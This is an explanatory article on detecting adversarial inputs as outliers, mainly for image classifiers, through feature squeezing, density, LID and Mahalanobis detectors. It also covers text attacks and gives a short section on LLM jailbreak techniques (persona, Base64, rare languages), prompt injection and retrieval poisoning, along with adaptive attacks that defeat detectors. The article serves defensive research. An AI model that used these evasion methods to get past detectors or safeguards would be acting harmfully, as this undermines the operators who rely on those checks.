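# Feature squeezing and isolation forests as detectors of adversarial inputs, from images to text embeddings

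## What are adversarial inputs, and why look for them as outliers?

An adversarial input is one that someone has made or altered to get a wrong or forbidden output from a machine-learning model. The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, lists attacks on simple spam filters from as early as 2004. Making models withstand such inputs has proved hard, so some defences leave the model unchanged and only try to detect the bad input before anyone acts on the model's output. Feature squeezing compares the model's outputs before and after the input is coarsened, while an isolation forest scores how easily random splits separate an input from the rest. Both methods treat an adversarial input as an outlier, unusual in some way that a program can measure.

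### Small changes to images

The best-known adversarial image is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph correctly. Goodfellow's group then added a pattern too faint to see, and the classifier labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, reprints the example.

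The pattern took one calculation. For every pixel, the gradient of the classifier's error shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would make the error larger. The attacker shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that hurts:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's internal weights and $J$ the error that training tries to reduce.

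Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, state the general definition. Take a model $g$ and an image $x$ that it classifies correctly. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial if

$$g(x') \neq g(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(x, x') \leq \epsilon.$$

In a targeted attack the first condition becomes $g(x') = t$, for some wrong class $t$ of the attacker's choosing. The second condition stands in for "looks the same to a person". Nobody has a formula for that, so researchers cap a distance between pixel values instead. Three distances are common:

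- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an $L_\infty$ cap the attacker may touch every pixel, but none by more than the cap.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. It stays small when many pixels change very slightly.
- $L_0$ is the number of changed pixels, however large each change.

The resulting images look quite different depending on the choice. Xu and colleagues ran a range of attacks on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A repeated version of the gradient method changed nearly every pixel, but only by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly one step of the usual 256 brightness levels. It fooled the classifier on all 100 photographs, with an average confidence of 99.7% in the wrong answer. An $L_0$ attack also succeeded every time, altering about 0.3% of the pixels, some of them by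 most of the distance from black to white.

### Text, where the change need not be small

The closest equivalent to the panda example in text is word substitution, since a word can't be changed by 0.4% the way a pixel's brightness can. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a widely used tool for this. TextFooler deletes one word at a time and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes. It then goes through the words from most to least influential, trying up to 50 near-synonyms of the same part of speech for each, until the prediction flips.

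To keep the meaning roughly intact, TextFooler compares semantic embeddings, which are vectors computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. It embeds the original and altered sentences, computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors (1 when they point the same way), and discards substitutions that push this similarity below a threshold. The formal definition is therefore like the one for images, except that it sets a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance.

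Jin and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to sort news items by topic, and the attack cut its accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%. It changed 22% of the words, or nine to ten in an item of average length, which is enough to be noticeable. Jin and colleagues had human judges check samples from other tasks and concluded that the meaning survived. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) disagree in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They studied four word-substitution attacks on BERT, partly by having people rate individual substitutions, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. If they are right, many of these attacks work by feeding the classifier poor text, which should be easier for an outlier detector to spot than a faithful paraphrase.

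Attacks on chatbots and other systems built on large language models are even less like the panda example. A harmful prompt is a request for forbidden content, whether or not its wording is disguised. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that a model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe common techniques, including giving the model a persona with no scruples, encoding the request in a scheme such as Base64, and translating it into a less common language. In one case, the attacker drew the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters.

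Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text from an untrusted source can override the application developer's instructions. The injection is direct when the user types it and indirect when a third party plants it in a web page, email or file that the model later reads. Poisoned documents are a related threat to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up material in a knowledge base and pastes it into the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that needs only one such document.

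Unlike the panda, these cases may have no legitimate original $x$ from which to measure a distance. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that image researchers wanted a distance cap because the correct answer depends on the input, and replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. A forbidden answer, however, is forbidden whatever prompt produced it, so the attacker can write anything. For example, a plainly worded request for a phishing email is an unaltered, grammatical sentence whose content is the problem.

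Rando and colleagues add that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that researchers commonly use another language model to judge what is harmful. A detector's measured success on harmful prompts therefore depends partly on who or what labelled them. This problem hardly arises with image labels such as "panda" and "gibbon".

### What a detector does

A detector gives each input $x$ an anomaly score $s(x)$ and flags the input when the score passes a threshold $\tau$. The simplest response is to discard the flagged input. Xu and colleagues mention others, such as sending an autonomous drone back to base or identifying and blocking the client attacking an online service. A chatbot may end the conversation. Xu and colleagues also point out that a detector can catch failed attempts, so an attacker who needs many tries to find one working input may be detected before finding it.

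The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial inputs, label them correctly and train the model on them. Xu and colleagues estimate that this at least doubles the computation needed for training, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it also tends to lower accuracy. It works best when the developers' attacks resemble the ones the model will later face. A detector avoids these problems because it leaves the model unchanged. But attackers can target the detector too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detector built from a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

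Xu and colleagues sort detectors by the signal they use.

One group of detectors learns what legitimate inputs look like and scores a new input by how far it falls from them. An early method took the vectors that a middle layer of the classifier produces for images, and measured how densely the vectors of legitimate images surrounded that of the new image. Isolation forests belong to this group. For text, the vectors are semantic embeddings.

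To build **a classifier trained on known attacks**, the developer collects adversarial and legitimate inputs and trains a second network to tell them apart. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt two such detectors and found that they caught about 98% of attacks on images of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, catching 70% of attacks meant also flagging 40% of legitimate images. Xu and colleagues warn that such a detector may also learn the quirks of the attacks in its training set and miss others.

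A detector can check the model's outputs for inconsistency by obtaining several predictions for nominally the same input and measuring how much they disagree. One way to get these predictions is to run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Feature squeezing instead keeps the network fixed and coarsens the input.

### The case for treating attacks as outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is an established field that also measures distance from normal data. An OOD input does not come from the distribution on which the model or detector was fitted. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a diagnostic system that confidently misdiagnoses a disease missing from its training data. They reserve the term "OOD detection" for systems with labelled categories, and call it anomaly detection when the detector learns from normal samples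 alone. Other authors use the term more loosely, and much of the work on prompts is called OOD detection even though it involves no categories.

Looking for outliers is attractive because the defender needs no examples of attacks. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders of language models who train on known attacks always lag behind new ones. They argue that adversarial prompts have to depart from ordinary language to work, so a good enough description of ordinary prompts should expose both new and old attacks. Wiyatno and colleagues report a similar explanation for images, that adversarial changes push an image away from the region where natural images lie.

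Adversarial inputs are not outliers by definition. An attack can look entirely ordinary, and a harmless question on an obscure subject can be OOD. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) lists the fact that adversarial inputs tend to look like normal data among the main difficulties of the field. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) ranks types of data shift and places adversarial images closest to the normal data, closer than images that differ only in style. The extent to which adversarial inputs are outliers has to be measured separately for images and for text.

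### Measuring a detector

A detector's measured detection rate depends on what the attacker knows. A static attacker targets the model without knowing about the detector, while an adaptive attacker knows the detector and takes it into account. Carlini and Wagner call these "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge" adversaries. One of the detectors they rebuilt caught 98.5% of static attacks on handwritten digits. But when they aimed the same attack at the model and detector together, it succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%.

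The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both, so either figure means little without the other. Researchers often summarise the trade-off with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

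A second summary, FPR@95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of adversarial inputs. Ganguly and colleagues use this definition, but many papers on images swap the two classes. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts normal images as the positives, so its FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal images. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of normal inputs. Its FPR@95 is 20% in the image papers' sense. In Ganguly and colleagues' sense, we know only that it is at least 5%, and it could be far higher. The AUROC is the same under both conventions.

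Neither summary reflects how rare attacks are, and *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that the AUROC can be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If a service receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 of the attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate inputs. Fewer than 2% of those 5,090 alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

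Vassilev and colleagues describe a real case with similar proportions. A commercial detector of phishing web pages sent the pages it was unsure of to human analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial pages among 4,600 of these. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using gradients.

Whether such a ratio is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Running a slower second check on the 5,090 flagged inputs takes little work compared with running it on all 100,000. Refusing service to 4,995 legitimate users to stop 95 attacks is much harder to defend.

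## Do adversarial images lie outside the training distribution?

Adversarial images are barely unusual in their pixels, but the classifier's internal representations of them may be unusual. Most detectors that treat adversarial images as outliers use those representations.

### The argument for, and its gap

Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and choosing them at random almost always gives static. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2021) that the images around a typical CIFAR-10 image vary in only about 25 independent directions. Mathematicians call such a thin, curved region a manifold. The surface of a globe, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space.

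In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) based their case for detection on the argument that an adversarial change must push an image off the manifold. Moving along the manifold can turn an image of one thing into an image of another, but an adversarial change leaves the subject the same. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, add that most attacks can alter every pixel value. Since only a few dozen of the thousands of available directions lead to other natural images, the altered image very likely ends up outside the manifold, though close to it.

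Feinman and colleagues called their argument an intuition and adopted its conclusion as an assumption. The argument has a gap, because small moves along the manifold can also leave an image's subject unchanged. For example, slightly brightening a photo of a panda still gives a natural image of a panda.

It can be argued that adversarial images lie inside the training distribution because they are so close to the originals. If an attack shifts each pixel in a photograph of an animal by one brightness level out of 256, the result is far closer to the original than a second photograph of the same animal would be. Karunanayake and colleagues also point out that most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors look for subjects of a new class, whereas an adversarial change alters only the appearance of a familiar one. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues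 (2020) define an altered image as belonging to the same distribution as the original if the change preserves the image's meaning.

But the pixels are not the only place to look. A neural network turns an image into a series of vectors, one per layer, and the predicted class depends only on the last of these hidden vectors. If the prediction has changed, that vector must have crossed from one class's side of a boundary to the other's, however small the change in the pixels. It may still land somewhere that looks normal. Feinman and colleagues distinguish three cases:

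- The vector stops far from the training images of the wrong class, where a density estimate catches it easily.
- It falls into a pocket close to the wrong class's training images and well away from the boundary, which makes detection very difficult.
- Both classes lie close to the boundary at that point, and the vector ends up near both.

### Kernel density and its blind spot

Feinman and colleagues' detector estimates how crowded the neighbourhood of the hidden vector is. Suppose the classifier assigns an image $x$ to class $t$. The detector takes the last hidden vector $\phi(x)$, compares it with the vectors of all training images $X_t$ of that class, and adds up

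$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each nearby training image contributes almost 1 and each distant one almost 0, so a low total suggests that the input may be adversarial. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as near. If it is too small, the estimate has gaps between training points, and if it is too large, the estimate hides the difference between dense and sparse regions.

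The group tracked this quantity while running an iterative attack on a few images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With each step, the density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two curves usually crossed near the point where the prediction flipped. The adversarial image was therefore moving towards the wrong class's region, and the detector depends on the image stopping before it gets there.

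On CIFAR-10, 92% of images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, had a lower density than their originals. For the one-step gradient attack, the figure was only 70%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. These comparisons somewhat overstate how well a deployed detector would do, because it never sees the original.

To cover the harder cases, Feinman and colleagues added a second signal. They ran the network 50 times with random parts switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. A simple classifier combining both signals reached an AUROC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.90 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The variation signal worked poorly when an iterative attack kept altering images well past the point of misclassification, because the extra changes made the network's wrong answers more consistent.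 Only 4% of the CIFAR-10 images altered this way gave more variable outputs than their originals. Density worked well on those images and was lower than for the originals in 99% of cases.

### Counting directions instead of neighbours

Ma and colleagues objected that density can fail to distinguish adversarial points from normal ones. In an example they constructed, a normal point and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The normal point's neighbours lie roughly along a line, while the adversarial point's neighbours surround it.

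Their alternative, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In general, if growing a region from radius $r_1$ to $r_2$ raises its volume from $V_1$ to $V_2$, its dimension is

$$m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

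LID replaces volume with the share of data points inside the radius. In practice the detector finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$, at distances $r_1(x)$ up to $r_k(x)$, and computes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

For points spread evenly along a line, the average logarithm is about $-1$, which gives an estimate of 1. Over a plane, more of the neighbours lie near the outer edge, so the average is about $-\tfrac12$ and the estimate is 2. In Ma and colleagues' example, the estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

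Under the off-manifold argument, adversarial images should have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than natural ones. A natural image has neighbours on its own low-dimensional sheet, while an adversarial image lies between sheets, so its neighbours come from several of them and together span more directions. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial images did have higher LID, and that the difference grew in deeper layers. They could detect it using only 20 neighbours for each image, drawn from a random batch of 100 others.

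### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, returned to plain distance but changed the ruler. For each class $c$ they average the hidden vectors $f(x)$ of the training images to get a mean $\hat\mu_c$. They then compute one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the vectors spread around their class means in each direction. The anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

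$$s(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

Suppose the vectors of a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A point 5 units from the mean is half a standard deviation away along the wide direction, which is unremarkable, but 5 standard deviations away along the narrow one. The Euclidean distance is the same in both cases. Measuring distance in standard deviations works on any set of vectors, including semantic embeddings of prompts.

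Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a good fit. If the vectors in each class form a bell-shaped cloud and all the clouds have the same shape, the probability of each class given a vector has exactly the form that a standard classifier's last layer computes. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network.

The full method adds two refinements. At each layer, the program finds the nearest class mean, nudges the image slightly towards it, and measures the distance again, which tends to widen the gap between normal and abnormal images. It then takes a weighted sum of the distances from all layers. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the last layer alone flagged 55% of house-number photographs, while the full method flagged 96%.

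Lee and colleagues compared all three approaches on attacked CIFAR-10 images, combining kernel density with the classifier's confidence. In each cell below, the first AUROC comes from a detector fitted on examples of the attack being tested, and the second from one fitted only on the one-step gradient attack.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
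| DeepFool (minimal push over the boundary) | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.78 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.94 |

The 0.16 is far below chance, so the detector usually rated attacked images as more normal than real ones. This is likely because the one-step attack tends to lower the classifier's confidence while the repeated one tends to raise it, so a detector fitted on the one-step attack learned to treat low confidence, rather than high, as a sign of attack.

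All three detectors in the table also learned from attacked images how to weight their signals, either across layers or between density and confidence. They had thus moved far from the idea of detecting attacks without examples of them.

Later tests gave weaker results. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) retested LID and Mahalanobis distance with six attacks on CIFAR-10. On ResNet, a common network, the Mahalanobis detector remained almost perfect against the one-step and repeated gradient attacks. Against projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of the repeated attack, its AUROC was 0.76, and LID's was 0.67. Mahalanobis distance without the refinements, which has almost nothing to learn from attack data, reached 0.56 against PGD and between 0.62 and 0.87 against the other five. This last result is the closest these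 experiments come to directly testing whether adversarial images lie outside the training distribution. It suggests that they are somewhat unusual on average but overlap heavily with normal images.

Their own detector did better, with AUROCs from 0.90 to 0.98 on the same network. It measures how much each layer's weights would have to change for the network to assign the image to every class at once. A second, small neural network uses these measurements to classify the image as normal or attacked. Because this second network is trained on labelled examples of both, the method is not strictly an outlier detector.

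LID also has a problem with transfer attacks, in which an attacker without access to the target network crafts images on a different one in the hope that they fool the target too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested LID on such images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found it ineffective.

### A detector fitted on normal images only

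Raghuram and colleagues designed their framework, JTLA, to use the hidden layers without any examples of attacks. Its parts are interchangeable, and the version they tested has four steps.

1. At each layer, find the input's $k$ nearest neighbours among labelled normal images and count how many belong to each class. Suppose the network labels an image "cat". At every layer, images that it labels "cat" typically have a certain mix of neighbours, with a share $\pi_i$ from class $i$. If the new image has $k_i$ neighbours from class $i$, its deviation from that mix is $T = \sum_i k_i \ln\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$.
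2. Convert $T$ into a p-value, the share of normal images that deviate at least as much. This puts all layers on the same scale.
3. Combine the p-values of the layers by adding their logarithms, a standard statistical technique known as Fisher's method.
4. Repeat the calculation for every other class the image might really belong to, then compare. The score is high when the image is a poor example of its predicted class and a good example of some other class.

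The last step uses a property specific to adversarial images. An adversarial image began as an ordinary member of its true class and should still resemble that class in some layers, whereas a photograph of an unknown object fits no class well. Dropping this comparison made detection clearly worse.

Raghuram and colleagues report average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold loosens. A perfect detector scores 1. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, JTLA scored 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on SVHN. PGD limited to one brightness level per pixel was harder to detect, with scores of 0.77 and 0.74. Using only the network's final outputs lowered the SVHN score against PGD to 0.63, so the earlier layers carry useful evidence. JTLA beat five rival detectors, including LID and the Mahalanobis method, in most comparisons. Those two did poorly when they were fitted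 on PGD images and tested on Carlini and Wagner's attack.

They then built an attack aimed at detectors like their own. The attacker knows the network completely and the detector partly, perhaps not its threshold or which layers it uses. The attack looks for a small change $\delta$ that takes the image from its true class $c$ to another class $c'$ by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \ln\frac{N_c(x+\delta)}{N_{c'}(x+\delta)},$$

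where $N_c$ counts the neighbours from class $c$ across all layers and $\lambda$ sets how much the neighbours matter relative to the size of the change. A true count jumps from one whole number to the next and so gives no gradient to follow. The attack therefore uses a smooth version in which each training image counts for more the closer it is.

JTLA usually outperformed the other detectors on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN a rival that adds noise to the input and monitors the outputs had better average precision. On MNIST, the version of JTLA using Fisher's method did significantly worse as the attacker made larger changes, while a version that combined the layers differently held up best of all the detectors. Raghuram and colleagues suspect that this is because they had optimised the attack against the Fisher version. If so, the experiment doesn't show how well the other version would detect an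 attack optimised against it.

### Do OOD detectors flag images that fool the classifier?

Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish two easily confused lines of research. "Unified robustness" means using one method to handle both foreign images and attacks on the classifier, while "robust OOD detection" means keeping an OOD detector reliable when someone attacks the detector itself. A method can succeed at either one and fail at the other.

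Chen and colleagues tested whether nine standard OOD detectors flag attacks on the classifier. They ran PGD against classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), changing each pixel by at most one brightness level. They set each detector to accept 95% of normal images, so flagging images at random at the same rate would catch 5% of the attacks. The detectors caught between 4% and 13% on CIFAR-10, and between 0.1% and 8% on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis method caught 7% on CIFAR-10 and 4% on CIFAR-100. They concluded that such images belong with the normal data.

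This seems to contradict the AUROCs above 0.9 that Lee and colleagues reported for the same Mahalanobis method. The results probably differ mostly because Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights using attacked images, while Chen and colleagues used ordinary outliers, which were photographs of other things. The attack also matters, since PGD was much harder to detect in the 2022 retest than the attacks in Lee and colleagues' original study. The hidden layers may well contain traces of an attack, but a detector fitted to recognise unfamiliar subjects does not necessarily detect them.

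Lee and colleagues' own results show the same mismatch in reverse. They fitted a detector for CIFAR-100 on one-step attacks and tested it on house-number photographs. It flagged 42% of them, compared with 92% when they fitted it on house-number photographs. If adversarial images and foreign images were outliers of the same kind, a detector fitted on either should have been better at detecting the other.

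### Can small changes fool the OOD detector?

An attacker can make an OOD detector accept an outlier or reject normal data. Chen and colleagues illustrate both errors with a self-driving car. Small changes to a picture of a mailbox can make the detector accept it as normal data, and the classifier may then call it a stop sign. Small changes to a real stop sign can make the detector reject it, so the car fails to stop.

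They perturbed normal and foreign images in these ways, again by at most one brightness level, and the detectors became much less accurate. The best detector on CIFAR-10 combined outlier exposure with ODIN. Outlier exposure trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. ODIN softens the network's confidence scores and slightly alters the input before reading them. The combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 on clean images to 0.34 under attack. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the share of foreign images it accepted rose from 4% to 99%. The Mahalanobis method's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.33.

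Chen and colleagues' remedy, ALOE, applies adversarial training to both kinds of image. The network with weights $\theta$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\,\max_{\delta}\big[-\ln F_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\,\max_{\delta}\,L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,U\big).$$

$F_\theta$ gives the network's class probabilities. The first term trains the network to give a normal image its correct label $y$ even after the small change $\delta$ that most damages the prediction. The second trains it to spread its probability evenly over all classes, written $U$, when it sees an outlier altered to make it as confident as possible. The loss $L$ measures the distance from $U$. The outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images.

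Combined with ODIN, ALOE raised the AUROC under attack from 0.34 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.20 to 0.67 on CIFAR-100. The paper reports these gains as "58.4%" and "46.59%", which are percentage points over the best previous combination. Even then, with 95% of normal images accepted, the detector still accepted 42% of the attacked foreign images on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. ALOE also did little for the other problem, since the same detector still flagged only 9% of the images that fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier.

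The limit of one brightness level was another weak point. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued that an image still looks the same to people after changes of eight levels. They retrained ALOE and other defences for changes of that size, then attacked the detector's own score. When both normal and foreign images were attacked, every earlier method scored below chance on both CIFAR collections. ALOE, with its score based on the network's confidence, fell to 0.29 on CIFAR-10. A Mahalanobis detector on a modern vision network fell from 0.995 on clean images to 0.000, which means its ranking was completely reversed.

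Azizmalayeri and colleagues also showed why some earlier defences had looked safe. OSAD's developers, for example, had tested it by attacking the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that test, they measured a detection AUROC of 0.81. When they attacked the detector directly, the AUROC fell to 0.54, while the classifier's accuracy rose from 42% to 78%.

The paper's own method, ATD, uses a network that has already been adversarially trained to turn images into vectors. A second network learns to tell the vectors of normal images from those of outliers. Some outlier vectors come from real photographs. A third network generates the rest and learns to make them resemble the vectors of normal images. During training, ATD adversarially perturbs the normal images and the real outliers, but not the generated vectors, because perturbing those made the results worse.

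| AUROC of ATD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Attack on foreign images only | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Attack on normal and foreign images | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The bottom row is a harsh standard because the attacker can alter inputs from both groups to make them harder to tell apart. An attacker trying to get an input past a filter usually controls only that input, so the middle row describes this situation better. The stop sign is the exception, since there the attacker tampers with a legitimate input to get it rejected. Judged by the middle row, ATD was a real advance in 2022, since ALOE's confidence score reached only 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 on CIFAR-100.

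## How does feature squeezing detect an adversarial image?

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for a coarsened copy, whereas the detectors described so far compare the image's hidden vectors with those of training images. If a wrong label depends on a faint, carefully fitted pattern, rounding the pixel values or blurring the image should disturb the pattern and change the label, while an ordinary photograph should keep its label.

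### Room for an attacker

Images carry far more detail than a classifier needs. A greyscale pixel can take 256 values, yet a person can read a handwritten digit in black and white, where each pixel takes only two. Reducing each of the red, green and blue channels from 8 bits to 1 cuts the number of possible colours by a factor of about two million. Xu and colleagues argue that this extra detail gives an attacker many ways to build adversarial images. A squeezer removes some of the detail by turning many slightly different images into the same one.

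A useful squeezer must undo the effect of the change to an adversarial image, so that the classifier returns to its original answer, while barely affecting the classifier's answers on legitimate images. Stronger squeezing tends to help with the first requirement and hurt the second, so any choice of squeezer is a compromise.

### Three ways to coarsen an image

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. For a pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $i$ bits, the program multiplies by $2^i-1$, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides back:

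$$q_i(v) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,v\big)}{2^i-1}.$$

At 4 bits the multiplier is 15, which leaves 16 possible levels.

| Pixel value | Times 15 | Rounded | Squeezed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 8.7 | 9 | 0.600 |
| 0.60 | 9.0 | 9 | 0.600 |
| 0.62 | 9.3 | 9 | 0.600 |
| 0.64 | 9.6 | 10 | 0.667 |

If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.58 to 0.60, rounding erases the change, but if they raise one from 0.62 to 0.64, rounding enlarges the change from 0.02 to 0.067. If pixel values were evenly spread, a change of 0.02 would cross a rounding point in about 30% of pixels, so the average change would stay at 0.02. Rounding at this depth therefore scrambles the attacker's pattern more than it shrinks it.

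Handwritten digits are an easier case because most of their pixels are already close to black or white. At 1 bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1. A change of 0.30 then has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. In a conference talk on the method, Xu and colleagues showed an attacked digit in which one pixel had gone from 0.012 to 0.312 and still rounded to 0. Another had gone from 0.571 to 0.271, and rounding enlarged the change to a jump from 1 to 0.

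Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. Xu and colleagues mostly use a 2×2 window and take the larger of the two middle values. Suppose the four values are 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 1.00, and the last is a pixel that an attacker has turned white. The middle values are 0.21 and 0.22, so the white pixel becomes 0.22. Averaging the four values would have given 0.41, leaving the pixel visibly brighter than its neighbors.

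Non-local means replaces each small patch of an image with a weighted average of similar patches found anywhere in a wider area around it. Random noise tends to cancel out in the average, while an edge that appears in all the patches stays sharp. The setting "13-3-2" means a search area of 13×13 pixels, patches of 3×3 pixels and a filter strength of 2. Xu and colleagues didn't use this squeezer on handwritten digits, where similar patches are hard to find.

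### Which squeezer undoes which attack

The attacks in the experiments differ in how they spread the change over the image. FGSM is the one-step gradient attack that produced the panda example, and BIM repeats it in small steps. Both change nearly every pixel slightly. Carlini and Wagner's attack has three versions, CW∞, CW2 and CW0, which keep the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_0$ distances small, respectively. CW0 makes large changes to very few pixels.

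The table shows how often a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the correct label after each squeezer. The CW attacks here target the next class in the list.

| Squeezer | FGSM | BIM | CW∞ | CW2 | CW0 | Legitimate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |
| 5-bit rounding | 17% | 13% | 12% | 40% | 0% | 94.6% |
| 4-bit rounding | 21% | 29% | 69% | 84% | 7% | 93.1% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 27% | 46% | 80% | 84% | 11% | 91.2% |
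| Median, 2×2 | 38% | 56% | 84% | 87% | 88% | 89.3% |

Rounding works against small changes to many pixels but fails against CW0, because a pixel that has moved most of the way from black to white stays there after rounding. The median filter removes such pixels if they are isolated. This kind of speckle is called salt-and-pepper noise, and median filters are good at removing it. On CIFAR-10, the median filter was the best squeezer in the table against every attack, but it also reduced accuracy on legitimate images the most.

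On handwritten digits, the two methods complement each other better. Rounding to 1 bit restored the correct label for every CW∞ image but for no CW0 images. A 3×3 median filter restored it for 67% of the CW0 images and 43% of the CW∞ images. Neither method lowered accuracy on legitimate digits by more than half a percentage point.

Xu and colleagues advise against just classifying the squeezed image, without a detection step, because an attacker could exploit the squeezer. For example, an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks uniformly grey to a person, but 1-bit rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the classifier's predictions before and after squeezing makes this trick easy to spot.

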